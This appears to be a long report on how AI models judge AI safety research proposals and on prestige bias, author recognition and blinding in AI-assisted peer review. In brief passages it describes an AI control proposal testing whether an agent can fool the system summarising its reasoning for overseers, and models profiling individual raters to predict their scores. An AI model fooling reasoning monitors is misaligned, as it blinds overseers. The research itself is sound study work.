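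Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. These gains look like real ability, but both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, so the same chance effects could have influenced both.

Four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, so a model's score depends heavily on how it judges those four. On the other 52 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 56% to 40%, while Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers was 17 points on the full test but 8 points on these pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

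The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. In the main test, the models had to predict one particular rater's verdict. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Which of the two models does better on TASTE therefore depends partly on the prompt.

The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because the researchers had talked to a partner and each model answered alone. Before the discussions, strongly confident researchers who saw a two-point difference between proposals for different questions agreed with outsiders 59% of the time. This is about the same as Fable 5's score, though it comes from a different set of pairs. The safest conclusion is that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals, but TASTE provides much weaker evidence that they did worse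 than one researcher reading alone.

Most of the outside researchers agreed with the correct answer on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16. A model that understands what experts in general value should do much better on the 63, but neither model did. Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 and 56% on the 16, and Kimi K3 scored 57% and 56%.

Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at judging safety proposals. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, yet both score near chance on TASTE. Guessing often produces a score a little under 50%, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only a score below about 40% would suggest that a model systematically prefers what the researchers rejected.

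Suppose an AI judge uses a knockout to choose among eight proposals, one of which is clearly the best. The best proposal has to win three comparisons to be picked. A judge that is right 60% of the time will pick it with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. The probability is 46% for a judge that is right 77% of the time, and 12.5% for choosing at random.

### What misled the models

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preferred proposal by about 4 percentage points for Fable 5 and 25 for Qwen3.7-Max. Part of this is randomness, since Qwen's answer also moved by about 16 points when it saw the same order twice. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though the final verdict averaged both orders. Averaging removes a model's bias towards one position, but it doesn't help a model that can't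 tell which proposal is better.

The motivating question also distracted the models. The rubric told both human raters and models to ignore how well a proposal answered the question and to judge the idea itself. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models based 42% of their written justifications on how well the proposals fit it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Baig and colleagues hid the question to test whether this focus on fit affected the verdicts. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the five models they examined most closely.

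| Model | Same question: hidden (shown) | Different questions: hidden (shown) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 39 (22) | 59 (52) |
| Opus 4.8 | 44 (33) | 61 (59) |
| Fable 5 | 47 (31) | 61 (69) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 (28) | 49 (49) |
| Kimi K3 | 53 (33) | 65 (66) |

Hiding the question raised the five models' average accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs from 29% to 47%, a gain of about three pairs, and left their average on the other pairs unchanged. The models no longer tended to pick the wrong answer on same-question pairs, but they did only about as well as guessing. Outside researchers agreed with the correct answers on 82% of these pairs.

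The rubric included a plain instruction not to count one feature of the input, but that feature still affected the models' judgments. This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to control prestige bias with an instruction.

Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66% and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The models' justifications are more informative than the scores. Models often worked out which techniques a rater liked and looked for them in the new proposals. One model wrote that a certain rater mostly gave 3s, marked down work based on synthetic data, and saved high scores for security measurements on real software. Such a profile may well predict the rater's next score, but it has little to do with why a project is worth doing. A model that learns from past decisions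 could just as easily pick up a panel's preference for certain laboratories.

### Importance, tractability and novelty

To find out what influenced the models' preferences, Baig and colleagues asked them separately which project in each pair would matter more for safety, which one a small team was more likely to finish, and which was newer. They compared these answers with the model's overall preference and with the researchers'. The ranges below cover the same five models.

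| The model's view of which proposal is more | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractable | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novel | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly preferred the project they considered more important, but their judgments of importance matched the researchers' choices poorly. Fable 5 and Kimi K3, whose judgments matched best (0.23 and 0.18), also scored highest on the test. Models and researchers both tended to prefer the less tractable project, perhaps because easy projects are often unambitious.

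Novelty was the exception. The models could apparently tell which proposal was more novel, and the researchers preferred more novel proposals, but the models gave novelty almost no weight. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to picking the researchers' choice about two-thirds of the time. Asking a model which proposal is more novel might therefore match the researchers' choices more often than asking which is better. Building a reviewer on this would be unwise, because the correlation comes from the same small test and may reflect the tastes of a few raters.

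### Agreement with experts and being right

TASTE measures agreement with very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers and another supplied 27. The other researchers' agreement shows that these two were not simply eccentric. But colleagues with similar training can share a mistake, and no experiment has shown which of the proposals would have taught the field more.

Expert opinion about untested ideas has proved misleading in a neighbouring field. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, recounts that Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts in natural language processing compare research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The experts rated the models' ideas as more novel, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers later carried out ideas from that study. An AI judge trained to match the experts' first impressions would have learned a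 preference for the models' ideas that the later results did not support.

The standard in TASTE also came from Anthropic, as the raters had to judge as if they were mentors in its fellowship. A score of 5 meant work that would make a good post on the Anthropic alignment researchers' blog, and the example was a well-known paper from Anthropic and Redwood Research. The filter had already favoured proposals that resembled those of the fellowship's mentors. The instructions to the model that wrote the proposals included "must be useful to anthropic" and ruled out most interpretability research.

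All of this is reasonable for a test of who can choose projects for that fellowship. But it builds one famous laboratory's priorities into the answers, even though no author's name appears in the text. If a funder chose the model with the highest score on TASTE as its reviewer, an applicant with a good plan in a research tradition that the laboratory doesn't favour could be turned down. A counterfactual audit of names would not detect this, because the reviewer would treat every name alike.

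### Two AI proposals in a real selection round

In December 2025, before building TASTE, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for the January 2026 fellowship. The other entries came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute. The people choosing among the proposals did not know that AI had written any of them.

The model had produced 40 proposals in AI control, the study of how to stay safe even if a model is working against its developers. One researcher read them all and chose three, and two colleagues picked the final two from those. They put the proposals into the usual format and made small style changes. One proposal, to test whether an AI agent can fool the system that summarises its reasoning for human overseers, ranked 37th out of 74. The other, on ways to make a model's written reasoning reflect how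 it really reached its answer, ranked last, and nobody noticed that either was machine-written.

Baig and colleagues conclude that a model can produce proposals that researchers find comparable to human ones, if people pick out the best and reviewers have only half an hour. They attribute this partly to the limits of quick human review. The evidence for "comparable" is thin, since there were only two AI entries, and one ranked in the middle and the other at the bottom. The trial also provides little evidence about how well AI judges proposals, because people both selected the two entries from 40 and ranked them.

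In a larger comparison from the same project, raters preferred AI proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time, and proposals from the elaborate writing process to those from plain Opus 4.6 about half the time. But the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so they would have produced the same result if one source had been far better. An even split is evidence that two kinds of proposal are equally good only if the evaluator knows that the judge can tell good proposals from bad ones.

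### Where a measurement settles the matter

Two months after TASTE, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave almost the opposite impression. It measured how well models plan experiments when somebody else has already chosen the problem. Its eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data, training a language model, or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent runs it and reports back. The model then plans the next experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours on a single graphics processor or 120 hours in all. Because the same agent writes all the code, differences in the models' programming skill don't affect the comparison.

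Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions. The best attempt on each task became the standard to beat. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours ÷ model's processor hours,

with both counted up to the same score, namely the final score of whichever attempt ended lower. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model got there in 20, the multiplier is 2.

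Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was faster than the best expert attempts, though perhaps only slightly. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The interval for Fable 5.1, 0.76 to 3.81, includes 1, so it may not have been faster than the best expert attempts. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of time, have doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration is in how quickly models reach a good result.

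Despite their similar names, TasteVal and TASTE test different kinds of work. In TasteVal, a program scores each attempt, so a model with a poor first idea gets a low score within hours and can try something else. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback. In TASTE, the model has one chance to judge a plan that nobody has carried out, and has to estimate whether the answer would matter. TasteVal doesn't test judgments of importance, where the models and researchers differed most, because the problem is fixed in advance.

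Kanke's study falls between these two. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five cheap follow-up experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then tried to run all of them, including the lowest-ranked ones. Of the 415 experiments, AI auditors and novelty judges found 194 to be sound, valuable and new. A separate review found that 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

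The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. A model that had done its own reading and literature search also did not make measurably better predictions than a fresh copy that saw only the paper and the plans.

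Even after an experiment has been run, whether it succeeded can be a matter of judgement. In four cases, models proposed testing whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three had set a difference of 5 percentage points as the threshold for success, and their experiments met it. The fourth had set a threshold of 8 points and its experiment fell short, although the reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. The reviewers and auditors were language models, so the study can't show whether human experts would have valued the same experiments.

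*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar contrast in political science: the newest models design better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly fail to pick better questions. The field and the kind of test are different, so this lends TASTE only modest support. But a reviewer of safety proposals spends much of its time judging what is worth studying, which is where the models did worst.

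Some safety research consists of argument, with no experiment to run. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses expert ratings to evaluate such arguments when nobody knows the true answer. Like TASTE, it depends on expert opinion, but readers can check the steps of an argument, whereas the value of a proposal depends on results that don't exist yet. A model could therefore be good at finding gaps in arguments and still be unable to judge which of two sound projects to fund.

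### Adding names to the test

TASTE does not measure prestige bias, because its proposals have no authors. A model that deferred completely to famous laboratories could get the same score as one that ignored them. Some status cues remain in the text. For example, one proposal would reuse a method from "Greenblatt et al.", a well-known paper on AI control. Baig and colleagues didn't vary such citations.

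An evaluator could use the same pairs to test for prestige bias by adding author lines. The evaluator could attribute one proposal to a leading laboratory and the other to an unknown researcher, then swap the names, and show each version in both orders. Because researchers have already marked a preferred proposal in every pair, the evaluator could measure both how often names change the model's choice and how often a famous name leads it to reject a proposal it would otherwise have chosen correctly. A judge that is right 60% of the time may make few correct choices that a name could overturn, so the evaluator would need many more than 92 pairs.

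The affiliation audits described earlier can't fill this gap, because the few safety-related papers they tested were finished work with results. A short proposal gives the reviewer less information, so a name could well have a larger effect.

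## Hiding the author and checking that it works

An AI reviewer sees only the text and tools its operator provides, so the operator can delete the author's name before the review begins. Howell and colleagues recommend strict blinding for this reason. They argue that blinding a language model can be mechanical and verifiable, whereas human reviewers often recognise established authors anyway. However, language models also often recognise established authors even when their names are removed.

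### Removing the clues and asking the model

A basic procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the file to plain text, which discards file data such as the author field. Delete names, affiliations, email addresses, acknowledgements, funding statements, and links to code or personal pages.
2. Rewrite mentions of the authors' own work in the third person, so that "our earlier benchmark" becomes "an earlier benchmark".
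3. Switch off web search, memory and any other source of outside information.
4. In a separate session, give the same model the cleaned text, ask who wrote it and where they work, and record how often it is right.

Self-citations are worth disguising. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave several models 120 new papers on language processing and asked who wrote them. Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one author for 61% of the 18 papers that cited their authors' own work, and for 30% of the other 102. Part of the difference may be because authors with earlier work to cite are better known. Rewording self-citations in the third person leaves the citations in place, so a model can still notice that a paper keeps citing the same group. An operator can replace every cited name with a number, but this makes it harder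 for the reviewer to check whether the work is new.

A reviewer that can search the web may find a copy of the paper that names its authors, and search results carry their own status cues. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) treats these cues as a separate source of bias, and varies five signals of authority while keeping the papers the same. But a reviewer without search can't easily judge novelty. One compromise is to have another program do the search, exclude the paper itself, and give the reviewer a description of earlier work that omits names.

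Account details can also leak. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw a coding tool quote the account owner's email address when it attributed a text the owner had written. They switched to calling the developers' APIs directly for nearly all of their tests.

In step 4, the operator should ask the model who wrote the text, not whether it knows the author. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Claude said it knew nothing about him, a minor blogger by his own account, yet reliably identified him from his writing. The operator should also ask the model to give its confidence and quote the passages it relied on, which show what to remove next.

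The operator should count refusals separately, since a model that declines to answer may still have recognised the author. Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the coding tool, but for only 14 through the programming interface. The operator should also use the same reasoning setting as in the real review. For Reddit accounts only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest.

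Wrong guesses matter too, because a paper may get a bonus when a reviewer mistakes its unknown author for a famous one, and counting only correct guesses would miss this. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving three AI systems 125 words of her unpublished writing. Claude Opus 4.7 named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer.

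About 100 texts are enough for a rough estimate. If the model names the author of 40 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 50%.

### How often models recognise an author

In the audit by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o mini identified who really wrote six of the ten papers. With so few papers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The researchers had presumably removed the names first, since the test would have had little point otherwise, but they don't say so outright. The model had no internet access and the published versions appeared after its training data ended, but preprints and press coverage had put the titles and authors into that data. After rewording the titles and abstracts, the researchers checked that the model could no longer name anyone.

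Changing the title and abstract stops a model from recognising a paper it has memorised, but newer models can also infer the author of a text they have never seen. Desai and colleagues tested this on 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, whose reviewers' names had never been public. One of the researchers, who had been a programme chair, ran the test himself so that nobody else saw the reviews. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews without web access or a list of candidates.

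Among the 120 new papers, Fable 5.2 named an author for 46% of those that an AI-text detector did not label as AI-written. Opus 5.5 took a further test on 34 papers that the detector labelled as human-written. Given five keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the topic, it named an author for 12% of the papers. It did so for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when it read the full text and had to say who wrote it. Replacing the title and abstract would therefore leave a good deal of identifying information in the body of a paper.

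Even older models can narrow down who wrote a paper from very little text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed two open models a title, an abstract and five candidate authors who worked on related topics. Qwen2.5 72B picked the right author 42% of the time and Llama 3 70B 40%, where guessing would give 20%. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is worse than guessing and so a poor estimate of what people who know a field well can do. The test resembles AI safety review in one respect, which is that the list of likely authors is already short when only a handful of groups work on a problem.

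The models recognise some authors far more easily than others. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer in none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and in 76% of those by people it rated 3. Gloire and Mitra found almost no difference between senior and junior authors, but their models could choose from a list that included the right answer. An ordinary reviewer has no such list, so the first result is the better guide. Familiarity isn't quite the same as prestige, though, since a reviewer's citation count correlated at only 0.11 with how often Fable 5.2 recognised them.

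Disguising a paper's style does little to hide who wrote it. After Gemini 4 Argon reworded the papers to make their authors harder to identify, Opus 5.5's rate of correct identifications fell only from 35% to 31%. Rewording also risks changing the claims, and rewording alone can raise an AI reviewer's score.

The choice of model makes a much larger difference. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 55%, Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. If two models judge research equally well, it makes sense to use the one that recognises fewer authors. But a model that recognises few of a field's researchers may also have less knowledge of the field, so the operator has to test both abilities.

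### How much of the bias hiding can remove

Suppose that recognising an author affects a model exactly as seeing the name would, and that the model is equally likely to recognise any author. If it recognises a share q of authors, hiding names removes 1 − q of the bias. With the 60% recognition rate from Howell and colleagues, hiding names removes at most about 40%. It removes less if other clues, such as an expensive experiment, still lead the model to suspect a famous laboratory.

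The table applies this to a gap of 0.18 points between strong and weak institutions, the rough estimate for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite given earlier. The recognition rates come from other models, so the last column is only an illustration.

| Recognition test | Rate | Bias removed | Gap left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ten journal papers | 60% | 40% | 0.11 |
| Fable 5.2, new papers not labelled AI-written | 46% | 54% | 0.08 |
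| Opus 5.5, new papers labelled human-written | 76% | 24% | 0.14 |

A model won't recognise all authors equally often, and this can greatly change how much bias hiding the authors removes. Say half the papers come from famous authors, whom the model recognises 80% of the time, and half from unknown authors, whom it never recognises. The average rate is 40%, so the formula predicts that hiding removes 60% of the bias. But hiding removes only 20% if the whole bias is a bonus for famous names, and all of it if the whole bias is a penalty for unknown names. An operator should therefore report recognition rates separately for well-known and little-known authors.

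The assumption that recognition works like disclosure is also untested. A model that can name a paper's author when asked may not use that knowledge when reviewing the paper, in which case hiding works better than the table suggests. An evaluator could test this by having the model review papers by well-known authors twice, first without the author's name and then with it. If recognition already works like disclosure, adding the name should change the scores of recognised papers less than those of unrecognised ones.

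### Clues particular to safety research

A safety paper can point to its source without naming it. For instance, only a few companies can experiment on their own unreleased models, and a method's name may be used at only one laboratory. Some of these clues are also evidence about the work.

| Clue | What a reviewer loses without it | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | Whether the result applies to the most capable systems, and whether outsiders can repeat it | "A model more capable than any on public release" |
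| A very large computing budget | Whether the experiment is big enough to answer the question | The scale that the experiment needs, with proof of access held back |
| A named internal tool | Very little, if the text explains what the tool does | A description of its function |
| A research agenda tied to one group | The assumptions behind the project and the work it builds on | The assumptions in plain words, without the group's label for them |

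For example, a proposal might include the sentence "We will run our in-house auditing agent on an early version of our next model." A blinded version might read "The team will run an automated auditing agent on a model that is not yet public." A reviewer can still guess that a large company wrote it, but removing the access to an unreleased model would make it a different and weaker proposal.

The names of the models under study are harder to handle. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a bias in which an AI judge rates identical content differently depending on whether it mentions famous models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, or anonymous labels. Replacing "Claude Opus 5.5" with "Model A" would avoid this bias, but it would also stop the reviewer from noticing that a study used an obsolete model, which is a legitimate criticism. The replacement should therefore include the model's approximate age and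 ability.

Drafting a proposal with AI may hide who wrote it but reveal which company developed the model. When Desai and colleagues asked models to name the human author of public peer reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written, the models succeeded for only 1% to 4% of the reviews. But Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anyone can write with Claude, so the developer's identity is weak evidence of where the research came from, although a reviewer might still treat it as a sign of quality.

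### Instructions, panels and rubrics

The easiest alternative to hiding the author is to tell the model to ignore status, but the evidence for such instructions is discouraging. Howell and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of identity bias in other high-stakes decisions. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that fairness instructions often reduced bias only superficially, and Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan found that bias persisted under several kinds of prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a similar result by Lou and Sun for *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. Telling GPT-4 and Gemini to ignore the number did not fully remove its effect. The same paper mentions that warning models about cognitive biases has shown promise elsewhere.

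None of these experiments tested an instruction to disregard the author's name and institution on a reviewer of research papers. The closest evidence is the QwQ review described earlier, in which a statement disavowing the bias was followed by the lower score. Unlike hiding the author's identity, an instruction could in principle still help when the model recognises the author. An operator can add this one-sentence instruction to a blinded review and measure whether it changes anything.

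Averaging several models' scores reduces random error but can't cancel a bias that the models share. All nine models in the affiliation audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues favoured strong institutions. Their average gap for accepted papers is about 0.07 points, by the same rough estimate as before, and a panel of all nine would keep it. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only about 0.005 points, but it may have been insensitive to everything, including quality. Gloire and Mitra found the same limit when they combined two models' guesses about authorship. Accuracy barely changed because the models tended to make the same mistakes. A panel is more useful if the operator chooses models whose audits came out differently.

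A fixed rubric doesn't make a reviewer neutral either. Macharla Vasu and colleagues based their prompt on official review guidelines, and the bias still appeared. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that randomly assigned earlier scores influenced judges that followed a rubric. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that changing the order of the score descriptions or the labels for the scores can shift a model's verdicts. It recommends listing the scores from high to low, labeling them with letters or Roman numerals, and supplying a reference answer that deserves full marks.

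A rubric for untested safety proposals works better with narrow questions than with a model answer. Nobody has an answer known to deserve full marks, and an example from one laboratory would introduce that laboratory's preferences. "Does the comparison group get the same training?" leaves less room for reputation to affect the mark than "How sound is the method?" Marking each question separately also lets an evaluator see which judgement changes when the author's name does.

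The evidence supports hiding the author first, then adding narrow questions and an instruction. A panel can also be added, mainly to reduce noise. Each addition needs its own before-and-after audit, using soft ratings where the model provides them.

### Why somebody should still know the author

One reason to keep a record of the author's identity is that somebody has to check for conflicts of interest, such as an applicant who is employed by the funder or advised by a member of the panel. AI reviewers add another conflict when a company's model judges that company's proposals. Desai and colleagues also cite work by Panickssery and others, who found in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own writing. An operator who knows which model drafted a proposal can have a different model review it.

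Accountability is another reason to identify authors. If a result turns out to be fabricated, or a project involves building a deliberately dangerous model, someone must answer for it. Christopher Mebane went further in a 2025 article whose title calls double-blind review "detrimental to scientific integrity". But an administrator who knows the authors can check conflicts and hold people responsible without revealing the authors' names to the model that scores the work.

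The only argument for telling a reviewer about the team is its track record, which matters mainly in funding decisions. An operator can share details relevant to feasibility, such as similar projects completed and computing power available, without naming the applicants' university or employer, although a detailed history may still identify them.

### Scoring the idea first and the team second

A two-stage review uses the team's record without letting it influence the judgement of the idea. In the first stage, the model is given only the blinded proposal and scores its importance, novelty and soundness. The operator then locks those scores. The cut-off for the second stage should be generous, because a single reading of a proposal is unreliable. If the recognition test shows that the model can identify who wrote a proposal, the operator can send it to a second model that can't.

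In the second stage, a person or a fresh model session judges whether the team can carry out the surviving projects. This reviewer should not be able to change the first score and should not see it, because an earlier score can anchor later judgments. An administrator checks for conflicts of interest at the same time.

The operator has to decide in advance how to combine the idea and team scores, and the choice can reverse the outcome. Suppose proposal A scores 8 for the idea and 6 for the team, and proposal B scores 7 and 9. If the idea counts for 70% and the team for 30%, A gets 7.4 and B gets 7.6, so B wins. If the team only has to reach a minimum of 5, both qualify and A wins because its idea scored higher.

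A minimum standard for the team is safer when the team score mostly reflects reputation, because fame beyond the required level adds nothing to the score. But it ignores useful information when there is solid evidence that one team is more likely to succeed. If A has a 50% chance of working and B has an 80% chance, multiplying their idea scores of 8 and 7 by those chances gives 4.0 for A and 5.6 for B, so B is the better investment. Funders will rarely know these probabilities well enough to use them this way, so a minimum standard is the more sensible default.

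This design follows from the arguments above, but no trial has tested the design itself. A funder could test it by scoring past applications twice, once in two stages and once with everything visible. The funder could then compare which little-known applicants each method selects and, where the projects went ahead, how they turned out.

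## Training a reviewer without teaching it prestige

Hiding the author's name from a model does not remove any bias the model already has. This matters most when a model is trained specifically to judge research, because its training examples come from records of past success, which may already favour famous groups.

### How a model learns to pick winners

The trainer collects pairs of papers or ideas with an already recorded winner. The model reads both and picks one. The training program then adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely if it picked the recorded winner, and less likely if it didn't. After thousands of pairs, the model can often pick the winner between papers it has never seen.

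Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a judge this way in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. Their model reasons about each pair and answers eight times, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. The program then reinforces the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

The model learns whatever separates winners from losers in the record, whether or not that is quality. Machine learning researchers call this record the *label*, and the choice of label determines how the model judges.

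### Citations

Tong and colleagues used citation counts to pick the winner in each of 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million posted up to the end of 2024. The two papers in a pair share a subfield and an approximate date, and the winner must lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. These rules control for field and date but not for the author's fame. The model's input is limited to titles, abstracts and dates.

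Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3 30B, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 new pairs of papers. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. An answer counted only if the model gave it again when the two papers were swapped. On papers from 2025, after the training period, Qwen3 30B's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

Suppose a famous laboratory and an unknown group post equally good papers in the same subfield in the same month. Each paper would earn 20 citations on merit, but the laboratory's name and contacts triple its paper's count to 60. The pair easily meets both thresholds, and the model is rewarded only for choosing the laboratory's paper. The table compares that paper with stronger ones from the unknown group.

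| The unknown group's paper is | Citations: famous / unknown | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 60 / 20 | Famous paper wins |
| Twice as good | 60 / 40 | Famous paper wins |
| Three times as good | 60 / 60 | None, pair dropped |
| Five times as good | 60 / 100 | Unknown paper wins |

If a fifth of the papers in a subfield come from famous laboratories, about a third of random pairs contain one paper from a famous group and one from an unknown group. In the other pairs, fame is roughly equal and the label depends on merit, so the judge learns a mixture of fame and merit. The factor of three is invented. In Uchida's conference data, submissions from top-20 institutions had about 1.65 times as many citations as the rest, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

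Tong and colleagues controlled for fame in one of their tests. They built 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair by the same university computer scientist, in the same subfield and from the same three months. Training still improved accuracy, by 8 to 12 percentage points across this test and another that matched papers by topic. So the judge has learned something besides who is famous. But it may also have learned to reward fame, because fame cancels out within each pair and a judge that added merit and fame together would improve on this test too. The test also doesn't compare papers from a large AI company with papers from an independent researcher, which is the comparison that matters most in safety research.

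*TastyBench*, a small benchmark of research taste, measures papers by how quickly they gain citations in their first 15 months. GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all predicted this rate poorly for 38 papers on training language models. *TastyBench* calls the measure flawed, partly because it may reflect access to computing power or the prestige of the author list. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about any AI forecast of a paper's impact.

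### Journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use a journal's decision to publish an article as the label. They reject citations because these build up over the years after publication and depend on the journal's prestige and the author's network. Their models read a summary of the article's question and theory, about 120 to 150 words long, without its authors, journal or results, and predict which of four tiers the journal belongs to.

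The researchers trained separate models for eight social sciences, each on roughly 2,100 to 5,600 articles. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

Status can affect this label in two ways. First, editors and referees may have known who wrote the article, and the experiment with Smith's and Inoua's names showed how much that can matter. Second, the tiers rank journals by prestige, so a good article in a lower-tier journal is labeled a weak idea. Experts assigned the tiers, and in seven of the eight fields they checked them against evidence that included citation statistics.

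### What researchers publish next

A label can also come from the directions a field later takes. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The proposals' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another, and the literature the proposals cited matched 26% as well.

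IdeaTaste is a test, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models for a similar goal in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*. They trained on 2024 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, then scored each new proposal by its resemblance to the closest 2025 paper. Their best model scored 69.7 out of 100, up from 63.0 with prompting alone. Expert graders compared the model's proposals with 60 derived from published papers and preferred the model's version 25 times, the human version 25 times, and neither 10 times. Wang and colleagues describe the score as a stand-in for quality, not a full measure of it.

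This label depends less on fame than citation counts do, because each later paper counts once, however well known its authors are. But famous laboratories influence what everyone else works on, and a good idea that nobody took up gets no credit. The label also depends on which papers count as part of the field. Zhong and colleagues found the 2026 papers partly by following citations to about 20 hand-picked landmark papers per area.

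The study's own blind review gives reason to doubt that proposals resembling the 2026 papers are better. Eleven reviewers gave proposals that matched one of those papers an average overall rating of 39.2 out of 100, compared with 37.9 for the rest. They did think the unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed (46.6 against 54.2). However, Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings of the six models.

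### Expert preferences and measured results

Anthropic argues in its summary of TASTE that human judgement is the only standard available for the questions that are hardest to check. TASTE's raters did not see authors' names, so a famous name could not directly influence their labels, but one laboratory's priorities did shape the test.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results instead of opinion. Their model reads descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and predicts which one did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both results come from the same paper, so one team ran the comparison and its fame can't favour either method.

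Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would work better, and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while models without this training did about as well as guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, it got 29 right (64.4%), and the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). It scored 63.6% on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, but with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 80%.

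Wen and colleagues also tested the judge for prestige bias by adding the names of ten famous laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. The judge remained accurate. Status may still affect which comparisons exist, since a laboratory with a large budget can test and publish more ideas. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. That would favour new methods over old ones, but the judge's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer.

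| Label | Control for field | Control for date | Control for author's fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (Tong and colleagues) | Same subfield | Similar publication date | None in training, one matched test |
| Journal tier (Gong and colleagues) | One model per field | Test articles all from after June 2025 | Names removed from the text only |
| Later papers (Wang and colleagues) | Three machine learning conferences | Trained on 2024 papers, tested on 2025 ones | None |
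| Expert preference (TASTE) | Safety proposals only | One model wrote them all | Raters saw no authors |
| Measured results (Wen and colleagues) | Same research goal | At least one idea newer than GPT-4.1's training data | Both results from one paper |

### Why hiding names from the trained judge comes too late

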